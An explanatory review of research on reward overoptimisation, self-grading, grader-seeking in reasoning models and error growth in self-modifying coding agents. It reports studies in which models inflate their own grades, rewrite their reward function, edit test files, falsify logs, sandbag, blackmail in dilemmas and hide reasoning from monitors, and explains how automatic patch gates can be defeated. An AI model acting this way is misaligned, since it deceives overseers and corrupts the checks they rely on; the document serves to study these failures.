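*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao and colleagues, measured how far a language model can optimise a learned evaluator before its real performance suffers. The measurements needed more judgements than people could easily supply, so the researchers used a "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, optimised answers against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

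For reinforcement learning, a simple formula fits the gold score R:

R(d) = d · (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data behind it. The score peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value when log d = α/β, which is about 2.7 times as far in d. Divergence is d squared, so a policy that peaks at 10 nats would lose its whole gain by about 74 nats, if the formula holds that far.

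Gao and colleagues also found over-optimisation with best-of-n sampling, in which a system draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest. The model learns nothing about the proxy, so it can't be aiming for high ratings, yet the chosen answers still score well partly because of the proxy's errors. A fall in true quality is therefore not evidence that a model wants high ratings, because selection alone can cause it.

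*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in algorithms that train a model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality, the formula above had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence, although a quadratic in d did about as well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. Removing the reward model doesn't help much because the policy still has to extrapolate from a limited set of preferences, and can do so wrongly.

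*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes the rise and fall in performance as established and asks how high performance can get despite it. It notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no clear law for its effect, so designers can't use that work to predict how much more data would delay the peak by a given amount.

### When a model's own grade is its reward

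A self-modifying agent may have to grade its own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when the grade is also the reward. They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. There were three conditions:

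- In the control condition, the model only answered, and an external score of the answer was its reward.
- In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the reward ignored the grade.
- In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was its reward.

On summarisation, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the honest condition. The two conditions used the same prompts, so the reward accounts for the difference of 0.37. The gap of 0.55 in the honest condition may partly reflect the use of ROUGE to measure accuracy. ROUGE counts the words that a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words can score badly. On film reviews, where answers are clearly right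 or wrong, grades in the selfgrade condition exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20.

Africa and Ting also prove a lemma that predicts the inflation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes. One action, which is always available, manipulates the observation so that the expected reward is exactly 1. Every action that works on the task earns at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that always manipulates then gets a total of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An agent that works on the task once and then does whatever is best gets at most

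r + γ/(1 − γ).

Manipulating is worth at least 1 − r more than working on the task first, so it always has the higher value. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, for example, manipulating is worth 10 and working on the task first is worth at most 9.2.

The proof is short because it assumes that the manipulation is available everywhere, carries no penalty and never fails. Self-grading meets these conditions by design, because the model only has to write a 1. A patch-writing agent that could raise its rating only through an obscure bug in its tests would first have to find the bug, and the lemma doesn't cover that search.

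The lemma also doesn't imply that answers must get worse, because an excellent summary with a grade of 1 earns the same reward as nonsense with a grade of 1. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat accuracy and inflation as two sources of reward that add up, but accuracy earned nothing in the selfgrade condition. A simpler explanation is that nothing in the reward pushed Mistral's accuracy down.

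It is also unclear whether either model aimed at reward. Africa and Ting trained them with REINFORCE, one of the methods that Turner's essay on reward covers, so Llama could have learned to write high grades without representing the reward. They could have tested this by telling the trained model that low grades now earned the reward and checking whether its grades fell before any further training. Whatever the model's motive, the experiment shows how easily a self-rating loses its meaning once training reinforces it. Separating the grade from the reward largely prevented this. Africa and Ting doubt that separation would be enough for a model that understands its situation, because such a model might inflate its grades to influence whether its developers deploy it.

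In *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks they could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. A small proportion of the time, models that had been through the whole series rewrote their own reward function, which no one had trained them to do. Training them not to game the early tasks made this rarer but did not eliminate it. A single fixed habit can't easily explain cheating that carries over to a new method, although a loose collection of related habits might.

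### What models write about their graders

Today's models often write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers some evidence of what they are aiming at. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) followed o3, a reasoning model from 2025, through a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" is the report's term for reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. In a test with an impossible coding task, for instance, o3's reasoning included speculation about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its answer, and whether they would catch its workaround.

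Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and ability. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in the alignment tests, none of which were used in training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because metagaming also rose in a test where the length of o3's reasoning hardly changed. Over training, o3 reasoned more about being in an evaluation when the prompt said that a high score would block its deployment, but not when the prompt said that a low score would.

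A model can think about its grader without trying to please it. In one test, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that the written reasoning often did not reveal why o3 had acted as it did. Further training before release changed the picture unevenly:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming at release | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions at release |
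|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

In the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success in the log test came from o3 learning to act well for better reasons or learning to stop writing its reasons down. They confirmed metagaming in about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic, but this kind of check misses any metagaming that the model doesn't put in writing.

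Newer models show signs of unwritten reasoning about graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several findings by Anthropic. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so it had been using that representation to earn reward.

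Written reasoning is likely to become less useful as evidence. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

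Højmark and colleagues devised a test that doesn't depend on what the model writes about its motives. They fine-tune two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards double quotation marks in Python code while users prefer single ones. The documents for the other copy reverse these preferences. Both copies then do ordinary coding tasks, and the researchers compare how often each uses double quotation marks:

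gap = (rate when the grader rewards them and users don't want them) − (rate when users want them and the grader doesn't reward them).

The gap will be positive for a model that aims at the grader's approval, negative for one that serves its users, and near zero for one that uses double quotation marks from habit. The researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

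The two preferences need to conflict because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's preferences, models drew conclusions about everyone else's. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain coding style and inferred that the leadership must want it too. If the preferences are stated in the prompt instead, a capable model may recognise the test. GPT-5.5 wrote its code in the users' preferred style because it recognised the test.

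To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this mainly to weak training, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

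They then tested four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps between those three changed much less. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have widened too. The growth in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

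Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its coding task.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
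|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

If the late checkpoint had followed its developers, the pattern would have been reversed, because the leadership wanted honesty exactly when the grader rewarded finishing instead. Before reading any of the documents, this checkpoint broke the promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise, so the model would have seemed fairly honest if tested only in that condition. It showed a similar pattern in a test where it could falsify a report.

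This is strong evidence that ratings can become a goal for a model, and Turner's account of training has to include that possibility. It doesn't show that o3 was a grader-optimiser, since approval may have been only one of several things it pursued. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, such as avoiding modification. The difference would matter a great deal in an agent that could edit its evaluator. An agent that valued approval for its own sake might set its rating to the maximum, while one that was protecting another goal could ignore ratings and pursue that goal openly.

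Training that teaches a model to cheat seems to strengthen its tendency to pursue the rating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks, and both learned to edit the test files. In Højmark and colleagues' test, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists in Python was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had learned more than that one way to cheat.

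The evidence of growth during training comes from one training run of one model, and the tasks were mostly short. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released version of o3. The method took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, and models sometimes failed to recall the invented facts during complex tasks. A small gap in a new model could therefore mean that the model doesn't seek approval or that the documents had little effect on it.

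### Habits that no longer earn anything

Some apparent reward-seeking may be habit. A LessWrong post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". The post says Claude Opus tends to make its work look more successful than it is, and keeps doing so even though it readily agrees that the user dislikes it. If Opus were trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge into thinking the user was satisfied, it would stop.

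A co-author of the metagaming report objected that models do adapt to what they believe the grader rewards, and cited the experiments with invented documents. The post's author had already accepted this, and claimed only that the behaviour depends on context and may appear in just part of ordinary use. The two positions are compatible, since a model could pursue ratings in coding tasks that resemble its training and fall back on habits elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues likewise treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks.

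Models are often helpful in ordinary use, and another commenter suggested this may be because developers train them with complicated graders and realistic prompts. These make it hard for a model to predict what will score well, so the easiest way to get a high rating is to do what the user wants. If so, the quality of evaluation during training has a large effect on what a model ends up pursuing, as Shah argued.

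A self-modifying agent that overstates its success from habit is neither a grader-optimiser nor a values-executor. Habit is safer than intent in one respect, because the agent isn't looking for flaws in its evaluator and so won't get better at finding them as it becomes more capable. But it may still report that a failed patch worked. If its reports feed into the decision to keep the patch, the agent will accept bad changes without any motive to do so.

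### Whether trained values carry over

Other experiments suggest that training can change behaviour in situations very different from the training itself. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could serve its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. They compared several kinds of extra training:

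| Extra training | Size in tokens | Rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to do harm in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

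The advice examples were ordinary chats in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI used no tools. Training on them worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test. The benefit seems to have come from the explanations in the examples. The rate of harmful actions was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The advice-trained model also did better on a broader automated audit than models trained on the test-like dilemmas.

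Training on documents can have a similar effect. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The models may have merely learned what an assessor would approve of, and the dilemmas can't rule that out. But this is less likely because the models learned from examples in the advice and the documents, without a reward to pursue. Giving the trained models false beliefs about their grader, as Højmark and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

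Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found improvements that carried over to new settings. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, though, and an agent's tendency to mislead itself about its own modifications is much harder to measure.

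Anthropic's later assessment is more cautious. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Success in one unfamiliar setting, though encouraging, is therefore weak evidence about how a model would behave while rewriting its own evaluator.

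It also matters whether instilled values last. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents persisted when they further trained small Claude models with reinforcement learning. But the tasks they chose for that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas o3 became more responsive to its grader during training aimed at capabilities. Kutasov and colleagues don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. An agent that trains itself to score better on its own tests could easily create such tasks, and each round of training would then reinforce the cheating.

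## Do small errors grow when an agent changes itself repeatedly?

When an agent rewrites itself repeatedly, each new version makes the next choice, and small mistakes in those choices could cancel out, add up or multiply. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues on realistic agents leaves this open, because it applies only to an agent whose first policy is perfect. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that when the agent is slightly less than perfect, the result depends on the kind of mistake it makes.

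### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek and colleagues take over the model of Everitt and colleagues, in which an agent with discount factor γ can get at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. They define four kinds of agent that fall short of perfect rationality:

- An ε-optimiser has the right goal and beliefs, but the action it chooses may be worth up to ε less than the best one.
- An ε-misaligned agent chooses perfectly by a utility function that is off by up to ε per step.
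- An ε-ignorant agent chooses perfectly by beliefs that get the probability of what it will observe next wrong by up to ε.
- An impatient agent chooses perfectly by a discount factor lower than the correct one.

The patch-writing agent is an ε-optimiser if it has the right goal and an accurate model of its environment but can only roughly estimate the value of each patch. It is misaligned if its goal is to close bug reports rather than fix bugs.

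### Why discounting lets errors compound

For an ε-optimiser, Tětek and colleagues compare the policy in charge at step t with the original policy, put back in charge in the same situation. On average, the later policy may do worse from then on by as much as

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

In the proof, if a loss of δ begins at step t, the agent values it at γᵗ⁻¹ · δ at step 1, so its first choice falls short of the best by at least that much. An ε-optimiser's first choice can't fall short by more than ε, so δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. It also can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), because there is no more utility to lose.

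Suppose the agent handles one bug per step and earns 1 for fixing it. With γ = 0.99, fixing every bug is worth 100. With ε = 0.01, the agent's first choice falls short of that by at most 0.01. The bound on later losses starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold about every 229 steps. It passes 1 around step 460 and reaches its maximum of 100 near step 918.

An agent can come close to this bound. In an example from the paper, every version installs a successor. With these numbers, the first 917 versions fix every bug and all later ones fix none. Measured from step 1, the agent loses only 0.99⁹¹⁷ × 100, or slightly less than 0.01, by failing forever after that, so an ε-optimiser might choose this chain of successors. At step 918, the agent will gain nothing more under its current policy, although the original decision procedure could still have earned 100.

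Self-modification can remove the procedure that would have kept later choices good. An agent that can't change itself and always chooses within ε of the best will still do so at step 918, but a self-modifying agent may meet that standard at step 1 and then install a successor that doesn't.

Heavier discounting speeds up the decline. With γ = 0.9, the ceiling is only 10, but the bound reaches it by step 67. In slides from 2021, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". If the designers really care that little about the distant future, they lose at most ε by their own standard. The loss can be a problem if they care about the long run and discount only because planning far ahead is too hard. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that add up utility over a fixed period without discounting. Setting γ to 1 in the proof suggests that the loss would then never exceed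 ε, but coming within ε of the best would be much harder over a long period in which every step counts equally.

The theorem for perfectly rational agents doesn't imply that nearly rational agents are nearly safe, and in the worst case they aren't. The result is also a problem for Turner's expectation that an agent that cares about results will allow for its own fallibility when it chooses successors, because the agent in the example has exactly the right goal. In this model, telling the agent about its ε wouldn't necessarily help, since its reasoning about its own errors is subject to the same error. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether an agent that could reason more accurately about its limits than about other things would be more reluctant to change itself.

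The bound covers the worst successor that an ε-optimiser might choose. Such an agent might equally choose a good one, so none of this is a forecast. Tětek and colleagues also calculated the losses from random errors in slightly wrong goals and beliefs, but only for agents that optimise perfectly. They expect other realistic models of imperfect choice to show similar long-run decline but haven't proved it. The model also lets the agent make any change at any time and has no designers who could step in. Designers who noticed the decline at step 600 could restore the original version, which would lose at most ε if it still chose within ε of the best.

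An average can hide a disaster, however. Suppose the agent installs a patch that works perfectly unless a one-in-10,000 event occurs at the first step, after which it never fixes another bug. If the event occurs, the agent loses 99. The expected loss is only 0.0099, so the patch is acceptable to an ε-optimiser. (The printed version of this example attaches the failure to the common event instead, which must be a slip.)

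### Slightly wrong goals and beliefs

An ε-misaligned agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 with the same numbers. The bound is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1 because the agent optimises its slightly wrong goal perfectly. The theorem for perfectly rational agents therefore applies to that goal, and the agent's successors will pursue it just as well as the agent does.

The factor of 2 appears because the agent can underrate the best policy and overrate a worse one at the same time. Suppose a proper fix is worth 1 and a crude workaround 0.98, but the agent values both at 0.99, so it has no reason to prefer proper fixes. If it always uses workarounds, it loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to 2. Random errors aren't much better. In a similar example, an agent whose estimates are randomly too high or too low by ε loses 0.5 on average.

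The bound does not answer Shah's worry that a slightly wrong goal can have terrible results. Shah's examples involve goals that are right in familiar situations and badly wrong elsewhere, and ε is large for such goals because it is the largest error in any possible history. An agent that values clear quartz as much as diamonds could make an error of 1 at every step in a universe full of quartz. The bound is then 200, which guarantees nothing because the agent could never earn that much. Turner's evaluation-child has the same problem, because his model of his mother is nearly right about ordinary plans and absurdly wrong about the blackboard.

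A bound that doesn't grow can also be large from the start. For an ε-ignorant agent it is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)),

or 99.5 with the same numbers. Suppose that one type of patch is always safe and another has a 2% chance of breaking the agent for good, but the agent believes that both have a 1% chance. If it installs a patch of the dangerous type at every step, its expected total is about 34 instead of 100. It makes the same small mistake each time, and eventually the mistake is fatal. The measure of loss in these theorems compares what an agent gets with what it could still get, so once the agent has broken itself, the damage no longer counts.

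Impatience can do just as much harm. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would choose seven perfect steps followed by permanent failure over seven failed steps followed by permanent success. If the correct factor is 0.99, its choice has a value of 6.8, compared with 93.2 for the alternative. Tětek and colleagues show that self-modification does not increase the worst-case losses from wrong goals, wrong beliefs or impatience. If an agent with one of these flaws also chooses imperfectly, its performance can still decline as an ε-optimiser's does.

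### Why no automatic gate can be exact

Designers could put every patch through a gate instead of relying on the agent to choose well. A gate that accepted all real improvements and nothing else would prevent errors from building up, but Moser and colleagues used the contrived patch described earlier to show that no automatic gate that always gives an answer can do this.

Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0. The argument runs as follows:

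1. Let the current program be p, which outputs 0 and therefore scores 0.
2. Suppose there is a gate that always reaches a verdict and accepts a program exactly when it scores higher than the current one.
3. Write a program q that runs the gate on p and on q's own code. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, and the gate has accepted a change that is no improvement.
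5. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, and the gate has rejected a real improvement.

Either verdict contradicts step 2, so no such gate exists. Step 3 requires q to contain its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that such programs exist. Since the gate always reaches a verdict, q always finishes too.

The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. For the patch-writing agent, q could be a patch that contains a copy of the test suite and runs it on itself. Moser and colleagues note that for a single gate, their theorem is close to Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial question about what other programs do. Their proof also gives an explicit patch on which the gate fails.

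Shah wants to give evaluators more information, such as the reasoning behind a plan. That should help with ordinary patches, but it can't make a gate exact, because the gate in the theorem already has the patch's complete code. Turner could reply that only an agent trying to beat the gate would write q, and that designers shouldn't build one. The theorem is compatible with his reply because it covers every possible patch, regardless of how often any agent would write a bad one.

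### Searching, randomising and hiding

Moser and colleagues show that it is also impossible, in general, to build a gate that doesn't judge every patch but returns one improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains any. This holds even if the gate can read the code that generates the list. In the proof, the generator proposes a program q followed by endless copies of the current program. When q runs, it checks whether the gate would return q from this list, and outputs 0 if so and 1 otherwise. If the gate returns q, it has chosen a program that fails. If it returns a copy of the current program or nothing at all, it has missed q, which now scores 1 and is an improvement.

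Randomised gates that are right at least two-thirds of the time face the same limit. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin flips for such a gate, calculate the exact probability that the gate accepts the patch, and accept if this is at least one half. That program would be a deterministic exact gate, and no exact gate exists. The calculation might take impractically long, but the proof only requires that it finish.

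Hiding the gate's code is more useful in practice. A program that defeats the gate still exists, but the agent can't easily write it without seeing that code. The protection weakens as the agent learns from accepted and rejected patches or reads reviewers' comments. A system that generates patches with no information about the gate can't learn to defeat it this way, but few self-improving systems work like that. Splitting the work among several models doesn't help by itself, because one program could simulate all of them.

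The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't an automatic procedure. It therefore doesn't rule out the human oversight Shah has in mind, though human reviewers also make mistakes.

### What proof-based gates must reject

A gate that accepts only proven improvements, like the Gödel machine's, avoids bad patches but also rejects good ones. Moser and colleagues prove that, for their simple score, any gate that relies on a fixed, sound proof system will reject infinitely many real improvements.

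Part of the reason is that the current program may score 0 because it runs forever. Replacing it with a program that outputs 1 would be a real improvement, but to prove this, the gate must prove that the current program never stops. No fixed proof system can do that for every program that runs forever. A computer could list every improvement the gate can prove by going through all possible proofs in turn, but no computer can list every real improvement. If the gate missed only finitely many, adding those to the list would complete it, which is impossible.

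The theorem doesn't show how many *useful* improvements a gate would miss, since the unprovable ones might include few that anyone would want.

### How a timed test can lose ground

Moser and colleagues also prove that exact search becomes possible if the designers limit how long each test runs, how many proposals the searcher considers and how long each proposal takes to generate. The searcher tests every proposal up to the time limit and returns one that beats the current program, if there is one. The trick with q no longer works, because q would have to run the whole search inside itself, which would exceed the time limit and make q fail the test. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the searcher can calculate them in advance.

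But the guarantee applies only to the score on the timed test, and repeated updates can raise that score while making the agent worse. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of programs in which every update does this. With ten tasks, the chain begins with a program that solves all ten correctly but runs over the time limit on each. Every update speeds up one task and breaks another:

| Accepted updates | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Failed | True score |
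|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update meets the gate's criterion for acceptance, but after five updates the true score has fallen from 10 to 5 while the measured score has risen from 0 to 5. This can happen without an adversary, since no program in the chain has any information about the gate. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss immediately because it would also count the slow solutions. It is still unknown how fast the loss could grow if the agent adapted to a schedule of longer tests.

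The usual signs of self-deception are missing. The test never overrates a program, because any task solved in time is really solved. But it underrates the original program, which makes each replacement look better by comparison. An agent that compared its forecasts with later results on the same test would find nothing wrong. A check for tasks that used to pass and now fail would also find nothing wrong, because every task solved in time stays solved in time.

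The damage is limited because the true score can't fall below the measured score, which rises with every update. This limit doesn't apply if the evaluator overrates bad patches.

Turner's proposal would help in this example if the agent knew about the slow solutions and cared about them. If its only information came from the timed test, good values wouldn't help. Shah wants the evaluator to become stronger as the agent does, and on that view the example is a reason to give the evaluator more time as well as more insight.

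### Error budgets for many updates

Even a test that measures the right thing can approve a worthless patch by luck. If each test has a 5% chance of doing so, an agent that independently tests 40 worthless patches has an 87% chance of accepting at least one. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets an error budget for the whole run. The kth test may use 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget, so the first may use half and the second a sixth. These shares add up to 1, so with a budget of 5%, the chance of ever accepting a patch that is no improvement is at most 5%, however many patches the agent tests. The agent can use past results to choose which patch to test next, but it must choose before collecting the fresh data used to test that patch.

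In one experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a setting for solving 36 numerical problems. It ran 2,000 times, with 40 rounds of proposals in each run. When it accepted any change that looked better on a sample of eight comparisons, 76.5% of runs accepted at least one change that made things worse. When it confirmed changes on fresh data and used an error budget, no runs did. Both versions started out solving 47.2% of the problems. On average, the version without these checks ended at 75.8% and the version with them at 77.7%, but the checks required about nine times as many comparisons. Errors were common in this experiment but did little lasting harm, presumably because a later proposal could move the setting back. A patch that damaged the agent's evaluator might be much harder to reverse.

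The error budget itself made no visible difference in this experiment. A plain 5% test on fresh data did equally well. When Wu and colleagues required more accurate solutions, even the careless version made no errors.

A shrinking budget also makes it harder to accept good patches. In one of their calculations, a test with at most 512 observations has a 28.7% chance of approving a modest improvement at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the level allowed for the tenth test. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) proves a more general version of this trade-off. Suppose a gate uses measured features to classify changes as safe or unsafe, and the features of the two groups overlap. If its chance of accepting an unsafe change shrinks like 1/nᵖ at the nth step, for some p above 1, then under mild conditions the expected number of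 safe changes it accepts is finite, and improvement eventually stops.

The limit is also severe in practice. If the two groups differ by one standard deviation, a gate allowed one expected mistake in a million steps will accept at most about 87 safe changes on average, even if every proposal is safe. A gate that proves changes safe would avoid the limit. Scrivens describes one that accepts any change too small to lead to unsafe behaviour, given a bound on how sensitive the system is. Budgets that shrink very slowly can also avoid the result about stopping. Wu and colleagues point out that a gate could collect more evidence for later tests, but neither approach makes the early tests less demanding.

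Improvements can accumulate while the budget lasts. In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that rewrite the code around a fixed language model. Their method accepts a change only if its gains on tasks the agent was failing outweigh the largest loss they would tolerate on the rest. If an agent fails 40% of the time and the average change allowed on the tasks it gets right is 0.05, the gains must add more than 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.03, to the overall score, plus a margin for measurement error. They prove that, with high probability, the guaranteed gains from accepted changes then add up over the run.

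Once the agent is good enough, this rule can't approve any further change. An agent that fails only 4% of the time can gain at most 0.04, but the rule requires a gain of more than 0.96 × 0.05, or 0.048. To go further, designers need better evidence about what each patch might break. The rule also assumes that the reward measures what designers want. With the timed score as the reward, it wouldn't detect the losses in the ten-task example.

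Errors can also build up when each patch makes the agent more flexible. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that fits curves to data and can add a term to its formula whenever this raises its utility. Each addition may look like progress, but with enough terms the formula can fit any pattern, including noise, and success on past data no longer predicts success on new data. Wang and colleagues prove that, for independent data from an unchanging source, the agent keeps the standard guarantee of learning from limited data only if there is a cap on the complexity of everything its changes could lead to. They propose setting such a cap, which can rise as the agent gets more data, and accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a minimum amount.

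These statistical guarantees assume that the test keeps measuring the same thing as the agent changes. Wu and colleagues therefore put the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of the error budget where the agent can't edit them. That may not be enough if a patch changes which tasks the agent later faces. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a gate meant to correct for such shifts, but offers no proof that the gate stays safe when the agent learns to exploit it. A patch to the evaluator itself needs a separate justification, because a test that the old evaluator passed can't show that the new one will judge later patches correctly.

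## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own code

Several research groups have built agents that rewrite parts of their own code. The groups usually leave the language model unchanged and let the agent edit its harness, the code around the model that runs it, gives it tools, scores its work and keeps records. Unlike the models that Africa and Ting rewarded according to the grades they gave themselves, these agents don't set their own scores, but they write some of the code and records that the scores depend on.

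### Propose, run, score and keep

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with benchmark tests. Their system starts with a single coding agent that can run shell commands and edit files, then repeats a cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring.
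2. The parent studies logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature to add to itself and writes the code.
3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks and then, if it does well enough, a larger set.
4. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The archive therefore holds many agents besides the top scorers. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, scored worse than their parents. Keeping low scorers helps the search escape dead ends, but it also lets a bad edit survive if later edits make up for it.

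Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so the real gain was about 16.5 points instead of 24. A score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so the optimiser's curse could easily account for the difference. The improvement also carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original harness solved 19% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the evolved harness solved 59.5%.

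The Darwin Gödel Machine can edit an agent's tools, prompts and workflow, but not the benchmark, the archive or the way it picks parents. It relies on a handwritten procedure to decide what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) makes that procedure editable too. Its system, HyperAgents, combines an agent that does the tasks with an agent that rewrites both agents. The system can change its prompts, tools, memory, logging and error handling, and how often it calls the model. The evaluator, task data, model and number of rounds stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

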